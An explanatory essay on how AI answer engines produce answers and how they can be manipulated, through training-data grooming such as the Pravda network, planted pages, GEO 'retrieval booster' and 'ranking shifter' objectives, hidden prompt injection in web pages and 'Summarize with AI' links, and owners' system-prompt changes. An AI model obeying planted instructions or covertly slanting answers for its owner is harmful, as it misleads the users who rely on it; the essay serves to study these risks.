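# Centralized answer engines as single points of failure for information manipulation

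## How answer engines work and where they can be manipulated

An answer engine is an AI system that answers questions in writing, usually after searching the web. The term covers chatbots that can search, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and the AI summaries that search engines generate and show above their links. Since the 1990s, people looking something up online have mostly chosen what to read from a list of pages by many publishers. Answer engines do most of the reading and comparing for them, and a handful of companies run nearly all the widely used ones.

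People worry that answer engines have become a single point of failure, an engineering term for a part whose failure brings down everything that depends on it. If every computer in an office reaches the internet through one router, that router is a single point of failure. With answer engines, the feared failure is a false or slanted answer that goes out to millions of people at once. How realistic that is depends on how an engine produces an answer, because different people can interfere at different steps, and interference has much wider effects at some steps than at others.

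### From question to answer

When someone asks an answer engine "which water filter removes lead?", much of what shapes the reply happened months earlier, when the provider trained the language model at the engine's core. A language model is a program that predicts what text comes next. The provider adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text, largely from the web, and then trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers. This training gives the model general information about water filters, such as that lead is harmful, that reverse osmosis removes it, and which brands people discuss. The information is spread across the internal numbers, so nobody can look it up or edit it line by line, and it ends at the date when the provider stopped collecting text.

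The engine may then search the web or answer from the model alone. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 through Google's ordinary search, its AI summaries and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only 56 of roughly 7,500 AI summaries and 121 of Gemini's replies had no sources. Some of the queries behind these answers needed no search, such as a request for the letters of the English alphabet, and others produced no meaningful reply.

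To answer the question about the water filter, the engine would run a search. The model first rewrites the question into search queries, often several at once, perhaps "lead removal filter certification" and "best filter jug lead test 2026". Users seldom look at these queries, but their wording strongly affects which sources the engine finds. "Best" brings up product reviews, many from sites that earn a commission on sales, while "certification" brings up testing bodies.

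Next comes retrieval, the step in which the engine fetches web pages to base its answer on. It draws on an index, a stored and searchable record of pages that automated crawlers have collected. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the common design as two passes. A quick pass, for example by matching keywords, cuts the index down to a manageable set of candidates. A slower pass then puts the candidates in order of relevance. It converts the query and each document into a vector, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions, and measures how closely the two line up:

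similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the query's vector and d is the document's, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction. The engine keeps the k highest-scoring results, where k is small, and discards the rest. The score measures whether a text is about the question. A false page about lead filters can score as well as a true one, so search companies add other signals, such as a site's reputation.

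The model then receives one long text containing the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions for every conversation), the user's question and the selected passages. It generates the answer roughly a word at a time. Nothing in the basic design separately checks whether a passage is true. The engine also attaches citations, but a cited source may not support the sentence it accompanies. Grossman and colleagues cite earlier research in which a quarter of the citations in generated search answers failed to support their sentences.

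### Four ways in

In security, a system's attack surface is every place where an outsider or insider could change what the system tells its users. Four of these places matter most in an answer engine.

The slowest way to manipulate an answer engine is through its training data. A filter company, or a government, can publish large amounts of text, hoping that providers will collect it for their next model. The manipulator has to wait for that model, cannot tell how much of the text the provider will filter out, and competes with a vast amount of other writing. If the manipulation works, though, it also affects answers the engine gives without searching, and the effect lasts as long as the model stays in use.

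Retrieved pages are easier for a manipulator to reach, since anyone can publish one. In Wen and colleagues' formal model, the engine picks the top k documents from a pool containing both ordinary documents and the manipulator's own. The manipulator must get a text into that selection and make it change the answer. Wen and colleagues call wording that gets the text selected a "retrieval booster". It is written to maximise the average similarity to all the questions people are likely to ask on the topic, which in practice means writing many variants, one for each likely phrasing. Wording that then raises or lowers a product in the answer is a "ranking shifter". Marketers sell this practice as generative engine optimization (GEO), which means changing or placing web content so that answer engines mention, cite or recommend something. GEO can be honest, as when a manufacturer publishes its real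 test results in a clear format, or fraudulent. Wen and colleagues point to a 2026 case in China, recorded by the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, in which language models allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products. Such manipulation affects only the questions that bring up the planted page, and its effect fades once the page drops out of the results.

A web page can also carry hidden instructions. The model receives both evidence and commands as text, so it may obey a sentence on the page that tells it to recommend a certain brand. Whoever planted the sentence can hide it from human readers, for instance by setting it in white type on a white background. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. In a related technique, which Microsoft reported in 2026 and Wen and colleagues describe, companies put hidden prompts into "Summarize with AI" links to steer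 assistants toward recommending them. Someone who clicks such a link for a summary also sends the company's instruction to the assistant. Providers train their models to ignore such commands, with uneven success.

The rest of the attack surface is the provider's own settings, including the system prompt, the rules that favour or block certain sites, the way questions are turned into searches, and any further training of the model. An outsider would have to break in to change these, but an owner or an employee with the right access could change them directly, and a government could pressure either. A new line in the system prompt takes effect in every conversation immediately and leaves no trace on the public web. Of the four places, this is the most literal "single point of failure", because one change can reach every user on every subject.

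### The page of ten links

Google in 2010 would have handled the same question with many of the same steps. It would have searched an index, selected candidate pages and ranked them, then stopped and shown the searcher about ten titles, each with a line or two of text. The searcher might have noticed that four of the pages belonged to shops and one to a public health agency, opened two and found that they disagreed.

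An AI summary can draw on as many sources as an ordinary first page of search results. Grossman and colleagues counted an average of 9.2 sources per AI summary and 9.7 per Gemini reply, against 8.8 on the first page. However, the AI summary and the links below it had fewer than a fifth of their sources in common, and the generative systems drew less on popular, government and educational websites. The model, rather than the reader, now weighs the sources. On politically sensitive and other high-stakes queries, 33.4% of the AI summaries and 5.6% of Gemini's replies took a stance in their text. A list of links can also favour one side through its order, but readers can still see that the sources disagree.

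The AI summaries' sources also changed more than those of ordinary search when the same query was repeated or slightly reworded. A manipulator therefore cannot count on a planted page appearing every time, but a victim or journalist may also fail to reproduce a bad answer that someone else received.

The older system was also open to manipulation. Over 97% of clicks went to the first page of results, according to research that Grossman and colleagues cite, although readers could look further. Getting onto that page was worth a great deal of money, so an industry developed around search engine optimization (SEO), which means changing web pages so that they rank higher in search results. Much of this work was and is legitimate, but much of the rest exploited the idea behind Google's early success, that a link from one page to another counts as a kind of vote. Spammers built link farms, clusters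 of sites that existed only to link to one another and to paying customers. Others bought links. In 2011 The New York Times reported that someone had paid for thousands of links on unrelated websites, which had helped keep the American retailer J.C. Penney at or near the top of Google for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding" for months. The company denied any knowledge of the scheme, and Google manually lowered its pages in the results.

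People could manipulate search rankings without spending money by coordinating their links. In 2003, bloggers agreed to link the words "miserable failure" to the White House biography of President George W. Bush, which became Google's top result for the phrase. Google did not change its software to counter such pranks until 2007.

Data voids have probably done more harm. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018 for a topic on which little reliable material exists, so whoever publishes on it dominates the search results. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas, before a gunman killed 26 people at a church there in November 2017. False posts tying the killer to the antifa movement reached Google's results while reporters were still establishing the facts. A ranking formula can't promote reliable pages that don't exist yet. An answer engine that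 searches the web has the same weakness and may make it harder to spot, because a fluent paragraph based on three poor pages looks much like one based on thirty good ones.

Ownership of web search was also concentrated. In an article on the chief executive of Perplexity, a smaller answer engine, Fortune reported that Google's share of search traffic had only recently dropped below 90%. There were many publishers, but Google's algorithm determined which ten appeared for most searchers. A few gatekeepers already controlled search, so it is misleading to describe answer engines as a move away from an open web. The gatekeepers' output has changed from rankings to prose, and Google now shows both on the same page.

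### How many people use answer engines

Estimates of how many people use answer engines range from a tenth of the public to billions of people, mainly because they count different things. The narrowest estimates count only use for news. In an international survey by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, reported in the chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents said they used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called AI their main source of news. Weekly use ranged from 5% in the oldest age group to 17% in the youngest. These figures cover only standalone chatbots, not the AI summaries in ordinary search, so they understate how many people get some news-related information from generated text.

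Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news, and 33% ask whether a news source is reliable. A manipulated engine could give that last group false information and also discredit the sources that might have corrected it.

Far more people use AI to look things up in general than to follow the news. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 poll of 1,437 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 60% said they used AI to find information at least some of the time.

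AI summaries reach the most people because Google shows them by default. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has put their audience at more than 2.5 billion people a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. It is less certain how often they appear. The Pew Research Center found them on 18% of the Google searches it studied in March 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. By that December, Grossman and colleagues got them for 51.5% of a sample of 5,000 real users' queries. Pew counted searches as people made them, whereas Grossman and colleagues ran a fixed list through a simulated phone in New Jersey, so the difference between the two figures is not a reliable measure of growth.

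The rate also varied by type of query, with AI summaries appearing for 93.8% of political queries but only 8.1% of trending ones. The Reuters Institute likewise observes that Google switches them off for some breaking news. Google thus mostly withholds AI summaries when new data voids form, but this does not protect against voids that develop more slowly, such as those about an obscure person or a minor product.

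Google publishes its own user counts for its other services. In July 2026, Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode, which answers searches conversationally, had more than a billion monthly users and the Gemini app had 950 million. By October the app had also passed a billion, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). The same person may be counted in all these totals, so they cannot be added up.

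OpenAI's Adam Fry said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users in November, up from a billion two months before, according to Schwartz (2026) in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*. OpenAI has usually counted weekly users, a stricter measure than Google's monthly count, but the total includes people who only want help with an email. Fry's claim that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google is more relevant. Southern (2026) explains in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* that this figure counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and adds that traffic data give a different picture. OpenAI has not said how it made the comparison, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* put Google at roughly 14 billion searches a day in 2025, and a fifth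 of that would be nearly three billion. ChatGPT was receiving only 2.5 billion prompts of every kind each day in mid-2025, so the claim requires very fast growth since then. The user numbers make that growth possible, but a fifth is probably best treated as a rough upper figure.

ChatGPT leads the other chatbots by every measure, but its lead has shrunk. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) cites data from the tracking firm Apptopia showing that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in early 2026. The measurement firm Comscore counted 33.9 million American desktop visitors to ChatGPT in March 2026, 10.7 million to Gemini, 5.0 million to Microsoft's Copilot and 2.7 million to Anthropic's Claude. These counts exclude phone use and don't distinguish people who ask one question a month from people who ask a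 hundred a day. Comscore's estimate of prompts, which Rijo reports, is a closer measure of reliance. ChatGPT received 50% of the prompts that Americans sent to seven assistants in June 2026 and Gemini received 30%, compared with 70% and 17% in January. Comscore did not disclose its panel size or a margin of error. Even so, such a large change within six months suggests that users switch engines fairly readily, although four-fifths of the prompts still went to two companies.

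## Three views of the danger

Many people rely on the same few engines, so a false answer from one could reach a very large audience. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some regard the few big engines as a single point of failure that propagandists and marketers will learn to exploit. Others think the engines resist manipulation better than the lists of links they are replacing. Still others worry less about outsiders than about the companies that own the engines and the governments with power over those companies.

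### A single point of failure

A manipulator who gets a planted page onto the first page of search results still needs people to click on it instead of another result. An answer engine doesn't require that click. If it repeats a false claim from a planted page, everyone who receives that answer reads the claim, usually without seeing a competing result. Tech Policy Press' *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency* describes the change as replacing a marketplace of links with "a single, pre-digested verdict".

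Wen and colleagues develop this argument in their paper on GEO, starting with contestability, by which they mean people's ability to understand and challenge how a system chose its recommendations. In one example, a chair retailer hires a GEO firm so that its products appear when people ask ChatGPT for the best office chair. A shopper sees the recommendation but not the chairs that ChatGPT left out. Showing three chairs instead of one doesn't solve the problem, because ChatGPT chose those three as well. Asking ChatGPT for its reasons doesn't help much either, because the same hidden process produces the explanation.

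Answer engines cite sources, so readers can check an answer much as they would check a search result. Wen and colleagues reply that citations show only the pages the engine selected, and readers can't ask why it left out the others. This is true, but Google never fully explained its rankings either, and few searchers looked past the first page. Those who did could find the lower-ranked pages, and anyone who doubts an engine's answer today can still run an ordinary search. The loss of contestability therefore depends largely on how many people check.

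Wen and colleagues also argue that small changes in retrieval can have large effects. In an invented example, an engine keeps the ten highest-scoring passages, the tenth scores 0.81, and a planted page scores 0.80. If a slight rewording raises the planted page's score to 0.82, it goes from having no influence on the answer to being one of the ten passages behind it. In a list of links, the same improvement would move it from the top of the second page of results to the bottom of the first, where few people click. Because so many people use the same engine, the new passage could change what they all read at once. Wen and colleagues connect this to algorithmic monoculture, the fragility that results when many people rely on one algorithm.

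To test how sensitive engines are, they put 30 questions to seven OpenAI and Gemini models, then asked each question again in slightly different words. On average, only 13% of the words changed. For each pair of answers they compared the set of websites cited in the first, A, with the set cited in the second, B, using a measure called the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (number of sites in both A and B) / (number of sites in A or B)

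A distance of 0 means both answers cited the same sites, and 1 means they had none in common. The average was 0.133 for the older GPT-4o, 0.686 for GPT-5.4 and 0.869 for Gemini-3-flash. Two answers that each cited eight sites, with two in common, would score about the same as Gemini-3-flash's average.

These results support the claim that retrieval is unstable, but they fit poorly with the idea that one manipulation reaches everyone, since a planted page may turn up for only some phrasings of a question. Wen and colleagues also do not report how much the citations change when someone repeats a question word for word, so some of the difference between phrasings may be ordinary variation. Their argument is stronger for changes that the provider makes, because a new retrieval rule affects every phrasing.

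Propaganda researchers reached a similar concern by looking at who was publishing. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) introduced the term "LLM grooming" for publishing large amounts of propaganda so that language models will retrieve it or learn from it. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, had examined the Pravda network, a collection of websites that automatically copy and translate articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. From a sample of ten sites, the group estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles a year.

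Hardly anyone seemed to be reading the network's sites. Its site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the Telegram channels linked from the sites had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, and scrolling often failed. The researchers concluded that the network's most likely audience was software, including the crawlers that collect text for search engines and language models. If so, the network's operators don't need to win readers, because a trusted answer engine will pass on their claims.

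The visitor numbers can't show what the operators intended. A cheap, automated propaganda network might look much the same if its managers only wanted to show their funders a high output. The American Sunlight Project itself offered two other possible motives: to saturate the web so that people would see the claims more often, and to make one claim seem to come from several sources. It also conceded that the network was "not necessarily effective". DFRLab, a group that investigates online influence campaigns, later wrote in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the operators almost certainly intended to shape models' responses.

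NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, brought the issue to wide attention. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of tests. It also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, who had told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The remark is good evidence that some propagandists have this goal, though Dougan had an obvious reason to impress that audience.

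*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) argues that false answers from chatbots may be harder to fight than false posts on social networks. Researchers can find a post, count how often people shared it and ask the platform to remove it. A chatbot gives its false answer in a private conversation, so other people may not know about it. Blocking the Pravda network's sites doesn't solve the problem, because the network keeps adding new ones and its claims also appear elsewhere. When NewsGuard repeated its audit in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods from other sources.

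One of Sadeghi's examples is Jepp Hansen, a Danish fighter pilot who never existed. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a missile strike had killed him while he was training Ukrainian forces. Before then, online mentions of the name referred mainly to an obscure 19th-century Danish immigrant to America. By inventing the pilot, the propagandists had therefore created a data void for anyone who asked about him. Several chatbots repeated the story. NewsGuard has also found Russian and Chinese state media quoting chatbots' answers to support their claims, which could spread an engine's mistake to more people. NewsGuard sells AI developers a product for blocking such falsehoods, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

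*Bad Actors are Grooming LLMs to Produce Falsehoods* (Freuden, Jankowicz and Marcus, 2025) locates the weakness in the models' reasoning. ChatGPT could correctly describe the Pravda network as a source of disinformation and then cite one of its articles. It failed to connect the fact that a claim came from Pravda with the fact that Pravda was unreliable, and to look for a better source. The paper tested GPT-4o and o3, which are now several generations old. Much of the disagreement between these critics and people who see answer engines as an improvement is over whether newer engines make this connection.

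### A better filter

Mike Caulfield teaches people how to check information online and has long been an enthusiast for ordinary search. In *comparing the wrong things*, he says critics tend to catch an answer engine in an error and conclude that nobody should use it. He thinks they should instead compare what a person learns from an engine with what someone of similar ability learns from a list of links. A link can lead to a false page, and a searcher can misread a true one. Caulfield admits that he doesn't know how a systematic comparison would turn out, and he discloses that he does occasional paid consulting for Google.

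Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, says in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that unbiased information "was never really a state of affairs". An answer engine can therefore pass on some falsehoods and still be better than ordinary search.

Caulfield's *Look before you leap* describes how links can mislead even when the search engine works properly. Someone who types "vitamin K eczema" gets a mixture of journal articles, forum posts, blogs and shops, because the query doesn't show which of these the person wants. A searcher looking for advice from a medical association may click in a hurry and not notice that the page belongs to a supplement company. With an answer engine, the same person can ask whether to take vitamin K for eczema, request a table of what medical associations say about it, and check whether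 a particular journal is well respected before opening a page.

Someone who follows this advice still relies on the engine's opinion of the journal, so the problem that Wen and colleagues describe remains. The method also takes some skill. Caulfield writes in one article that engines have solved the problem of irrelevant results "if you have the right skills", and in the other that skill matters much less with an engine than with search. Both could be true if a beginner gets a decent first answer and an expert can get a much better one. But fewer than half of the chatbot news users in the Reuters Institute's survey ask follow-up questions, so many people may never go beyond the first answer.

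Engines can also check some claims without being asked. When researchers from NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. In another test, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it, and all the chatbots rejected the premise. Someone who types the same question into a search engine may find pages that share the mistake, because those pages match the wording best. Engines can also read many languages. Caulfield told NPR about a conspiracy theory that only a Turkish source had debunked. An English speaker would probably never have found that source, but the engine found it and summarised the correction.

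In NPR's overall results, chatbots did better than search results, but AI summaries did worse than both. This exception matters because AI summaries have by far the largest audience.

Caulfield's remedy for a bad answer is to ask the engine to look at the evidence again. *Is the LLM response wrong* (Willison, 2025) describes one of Caulfield's demonstrations, in which Google's AI Mode usually recognised a piece of misinformation about a photograph but sometimes accepted it. When Caulfield asked for the evidence for and against the photograph being real, AI Mode began cautiously and then correctly concluded that it was fake. Asking again is useful for people who already have doubts, but someone who has just read a confident false answer has little reason to do it.

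Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, apply the case for answer engines to Russian propaganda. They argue that three conditions must hold before a user reads it as fact. The user has to ask a very specific question, reliable sources must have said little about the topic, and the chatbot's safeguards must fail. Most people's questions don't meet even the first condition. The three conditions probably aren't independent, because very specific questions are often about neglected topics, and a model with no reliable text to consult is more likely to accept a false one. The risk is therefore higher than the tiny figure produced by multiplying the three separate probabilities, although it may still be low.

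Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safeguards, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had labelled it disinformation. They attribute most of the remaining errors to data voids rather than successful grooming. They think journalists, researchers and search companies should fill the voids with reliable material, and that exaggerating the foreign threat could itself do harm. Russian campaigns often overstate their influence to justify their budgets, and alarm about disinformation can make people distrust accurate news or support repressive laws.

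The two sides are closer than the argument over NewsGuard's figures suggests. Sadeghi also thinks that chatbots are reliable on well-covered events and fail mainly in data voids, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void deliberately. They disagree about how often people ask about topics in those voids. Jepp Hansen's story supports Sadeghi, because inventing a name is easy and immediately creates a void. However, the story had to reach people some other way first, since nobody asks a chatbot about an imaginary pilot they haven't heard of.

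Supporters of the engines can also argue that the large shared audience that makes a failure so harmful means a repair benefits more people. If a thousand websites repeat a false claim, no one can correct them all, but a provider that makes its engine reject the claim protects every user of that engine. After NPR showed Microsoft which questions its AI summaries had got wrong, the company's search engine stopped generating summaries for those questions. Google could already demote a bad page for all searchers, as it did with J.C. Penney's, but an answer engine could also reject a claim wherever it appears.

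A writer for the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 agrees that commercial search has done a lot of harm but denies that this makes any particular replacement better. The writer adds that the same commercial interests still control people's access to information. Caulfield could accept the first point, since he asks for a fair comparison and doesn't claim to know the result. The second point is harder for him to answer, because an engine can reject outsiders' falsehoods very well and still serve its owner's interests.

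### The people in control

A propagandist has to find a way to get propaganda into the engine's answers, but the engine's owner can change those answers directly. Better filters don't stop the owner, and taking away the owner's access to the settings would also prevent repairs. For example, a provider that can block the Pravda network for every user can also block a newspaper.

*Grok, Is This True?* (Kreuder, 2025) gives this concern its clearest philosophical form. Nicholas Kreuder, an applied ethicist, draws on the idea of republican freedom, according to which people are free only if their prospects don't depend on someone else's arbitrary preferences. He imagines a student whose rich but vindictive uncle pays for medical school. Even if the uncle never withdraws the money, he dominates the student, who has to live knowing that his uncle could.

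Kreuder thinks that the owners of chatbots hold similar power over people who depend on them for information. He was writing after xAI added new instructions to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, which produced antisemitic posts a few days later. His argument doesn't depend on an owner ever misusing the engine, though. If the owner can at any time change what millions of people read, those people are already under its power. A well-meaning owner therefore isn't a sufficient safeguard, and users would need some limit on what the owner can do.

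Newspaper owners and search companies have always had some of this power. Kreuder answers that a provider can change a chatbot's output at any moment without telling anyone. A publisher can't do that to an encyclopedia already on someone's shelf, but Google's rankings could also change overnight. The argument also depends on how hard it is to switch providers. The student can't easily find another uncle, but Comscore's figures suggest that people move between chatbots fairly readily, which weakens any single owner's hold over them. Switching gives less protection against a government that can pressure all the owners.

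*Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) is more concerned with governments. It warns of "authoritarian capture", in which a state or a company takes over a system people use to find information in order to manipulate public opinion. Its examples include China's requirement that AI models respect "core socialist values" and a 2025 American executive order that stops federal agencies from buying models with certain ideas about race and gender built in. The paper treats these as new versions of governments' old efforts to control the press and broadcasting.

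Mitra and colleagues doubt that technical safeguards can stop an owner from imposing its views, because outsiders know so little about how companies train their models. They would rather give communities, especially marginalised ones, the power to change the systems they use. They state their politics openly and reject neutrality between oppressors and the oppressed. Readers who don't share those politics can still accept their more general point that safeguards offer little protection from an owner who controls them.

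The techniques companies use to make models safe could also help them censor information. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that providers can use alignment methods, which train a model to behave as its developers intend, to enforce their own political agendas. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) adds that a developer can favour an opinion through its choice of training data. That would be harder to detect than a new line in a system prompt, because no single written instruction would cause the slant.

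Worries about this kind of power are older than chatbots. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments published in 2015 in which biased search rankings changed people's voting preferences, by as much as 80% in some demographic groups. It extends the idea to voice assistants and search engines that give a single answer. A company could already favour one side by how it ranked links, and with a single answer it can also leave the other side out.

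People may not realise that the AI model they have chosen is partisan, whereas someone who buys a newspaper usually has some idea of its politics. As *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, many people will choose a model because it is cheap or popular, and wealthy people could finance one for political influence, as some do with newspapers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) raises the possibility that even if both sides in a political contest have access to the best AI, the companies that build and control it will gain leverage over both.

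Owners face practical limits, however. When Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" into conversations about baseball, people noticed at once. A subtler approach may achieve little. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot with secret instructions to argue about a policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The chatbot moved users' opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation. But it was slipping opinions into other conversations, and an owner might have more influence by falsifying the answer to a factual question that people were already asking.

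### How many people would each system mislead?

A simple calculation makes it easier to compare these arguments. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a million people look up a topic about which someone is spreading a false claim. The number who end up believing the claim is

people misled = N × s × r × b

where N is the number of people who ask, s is the share whose results or answer contain the claim, r is the share of those who read it, and b is the share of readers who believe it.

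| | List of links | Answer engine |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who ask (N) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share whose results or answer contain the claim (s) | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those who read it (r) | 10% | 100% |
| Share of readers who believe it (b) | 50% | 50% |
| People misled | 10,000 | 100,000 |

With links, a false page appears for 200,000 people, of whom 20,000 open it and 10,000 believe it. With an engine, all 200,000 people read the claim in their answer, and 100,000 believe it. The engine misleads ten times as many people even though the manipulation succeeds equally often.

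To do no more harm than the links, the answer engine would have to include the claim in at most 2% of its answers, since 1,000,000 × 2% × 100% × 50% is 10,000. It would have to leave the claim out in nine out of ten cases where the search engine would have listed it. An answer engine can therefore filter out false claims much better than a search engine and still mislead more people.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 30% of the people who see the false link open it, the links mislead 30,000 people, and the engine breaks even at 6%. If people who open the false page also see nine competing results, and only a quarter of them believe the false page, the links mislead 5,000 people, and the engine breaks even at 1%. The calculation also leaves out searchers who pick up a false claim from a headline without opening the page, and people who already believed the claim but may be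 corrected by an engine.

Alyukov and colleagues would object to the figure of one million, because they argue that propaganda gets through mainly on obscure questions, which few people ask. If 5,000 people ask about an obscure claim and the engine accepts it half the time, 2,500 people read it, and if half of them believe it, 1,250 are misled. Sadeghi could answer that a network publishing millions of articles doesn't depend on one claim. Eighty such claims would mislead 100,000 people if a different 5,000 people asked about each one.

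The owner of an answer engine could raise s to 100% by instructing it directly, which would mislead 500,000 of the million people. The owner of a search engine could also show the false page to everyone, but if only a tenth of them opened it, 50,000 would believe it.

The harm also depends on how long the fault lasts. If a different million people ask every day, an engine that gives the false answer for ten days misleads a million people in total. The links would take 100 days to mislead as many, so the engine's disadvantage disappears if its provider fixes the fault ten times as quickly.

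### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions.

| Question | Single point of failure | Better filter | Control by the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does manipulation succeed? | Often, where reliable sources are scarce | Rarely, because engines compare sources | Almost whenever the owner wants |
| How many users does it reach? | Most people who ask about the topic | Few, because the vulnerable topics are obscure | Potentially every user, on any topic |
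| Do readers check? | Seldom, because they see one fluent answer | More easily than before, by questioning the engine | Only usefully if they look outside the engine |
| How long does it last? | A long time, because errors are private and claims return on new sites | A short time, because one repair protects everyone | Until the owner stops or someone exposes it |

The answers affect one another, because people who find an engine reliable are likely to check it less. Suppose better filtering cuts the share of answers containing the false claim from 20% to 4%, and users' growing trust raises the share who believe what they read from 50% to 75%. Outsiders would then mislead 30,000 of the million people instead of 100,000, but the owner could mislead 750,000 instead of 500,000.

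## How easily companies and pranksters change answers

The calculation of how many people an answer engine might mislead used an invented figure, 20%, for the share of answers containing a false claim. But journalists and researchers have planted false claims on the web to see how often engines repeat them. In February 2026 the BBC's Thomas Germain used his own website to publish a made-up ranking of technology reporters by how well they ate hot dogs, with himself in first place. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

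Germain created his own data void by picking a subject that nobody else had written about, so ChatGPT had no better evidence to weigh against his page. An ordinary search would probably have put his page near the top too, but a searcher who opened it would have seen that Germain had written the ranking that named him champion. That clue is easy to miss once an engine has restated the page's claim as fact.

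### Jokes that engines took seriously

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted studies of it as preprints, which are papers that no journal has reviewed. She had been teaching students where language models get their information, as she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Anyone who read the studies would have recognized that they were fake. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they credited funding from the Galactic Triad and thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the entire paper was made up.

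ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity described the disease as real anyway, NDTV reported. A group of medical researchers in India also treated it as real and cited the preprints in a peer-reviewed article. Their article could have reinforced the engines' mistake, because peer-reviewed articles are sources that should expose a hoax. The chatbots' answers changed after Osmanovic Thunström went public, either because the engines could now find her explanation or because the providers intervened.

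A parody that misleads one engine may not mislead another. The Decoder found a Google AI summary that presented "Kyloren syndrome", which came from a parody paper about mitochondria, as a real medical condition. ChatGPT's search identified the paper as a parody, and Perplexity didn't cite it. Yet both had repeated false claims about bixonimania. With so few cases, it is hard to say whether one engine is less prone to these errors than another, but someone who checks a strange answer on a second engine has a fair chance of catching the error.

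### Getting retrieved, then changing the answer

A company that wants ChatGPT to recommend its water filter has a harder job than Germain, because many pages about water filters already exist. The company has to get its text retrieved, and the text then has to change what the engine writes. Wen and colleagues call the two parts of such a text the "retrieval booster" and the "ranking shifter", and give each its own objective.

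Let t be the topic, here the company's filter, and let Π(t) be the questions people ask about it, weighted by how often they ask each one. For the retrieval booster, b, the company wants to

maximise J_boost(b) = E_{q∼Π(t)} [Sim(q, b)], with length(b) ≤ L

E is the average over all questions q, Sim is the similarity between a question and the text, and L is a limit on the text's length. Suppose people ask three questions equally often, and the text scores 0.9 on one, 0.5 on another and 0.4 on the last. J_boost is then the average of these scores, 0.6. Text that closely matches one phrasing but misses the others gets a low J_boost.

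The objective for the ranking shifter, c, is

J_shift(c | b) = E_{q∼Π(t)} [U(q, t; C(q))]

C(q) is the set of passages the engine selects for question q, and U measures how far the filter moves up the answer or how much more exposure it gets. The company chooses c to maximize this average. If it wanted to damage a rival's filter, it would minimize that filter's average.

A passage that the engine never selects can't change the answer, so success at the second task depends on the first. If the engine selects the text for a share p of the questions, and the text lifts the filter by an average of g places whenever that happens, then

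J_shift = p × g

Text that lifts the filter four places when selected, but is selected for only one question in ten, lifts it 0.4 places on average. Experiments differ in whether they measure the chance of selection (p) or the gain once selected (g). Wen and colleagues point out that most academic studies give the manipulated text directly to the model, so they set p at 1 and measure only g. GEO firms can't do this, so they work on both, often by placing material on outside sites that engines already cite.

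Honest and dishonest companies pursue the same two objectives, but Wen and colleagues distinguish them by the limits they accept. An honest company makes its facts clearer, adds genuine references and keeps every claim checkable. A dishonest one invents statistics or endorsements, or plants commands for the model. An engine that rewards well-organised evidence therefore gives both kinds of company a reason to supply it, even though the dishonest one can make it up.

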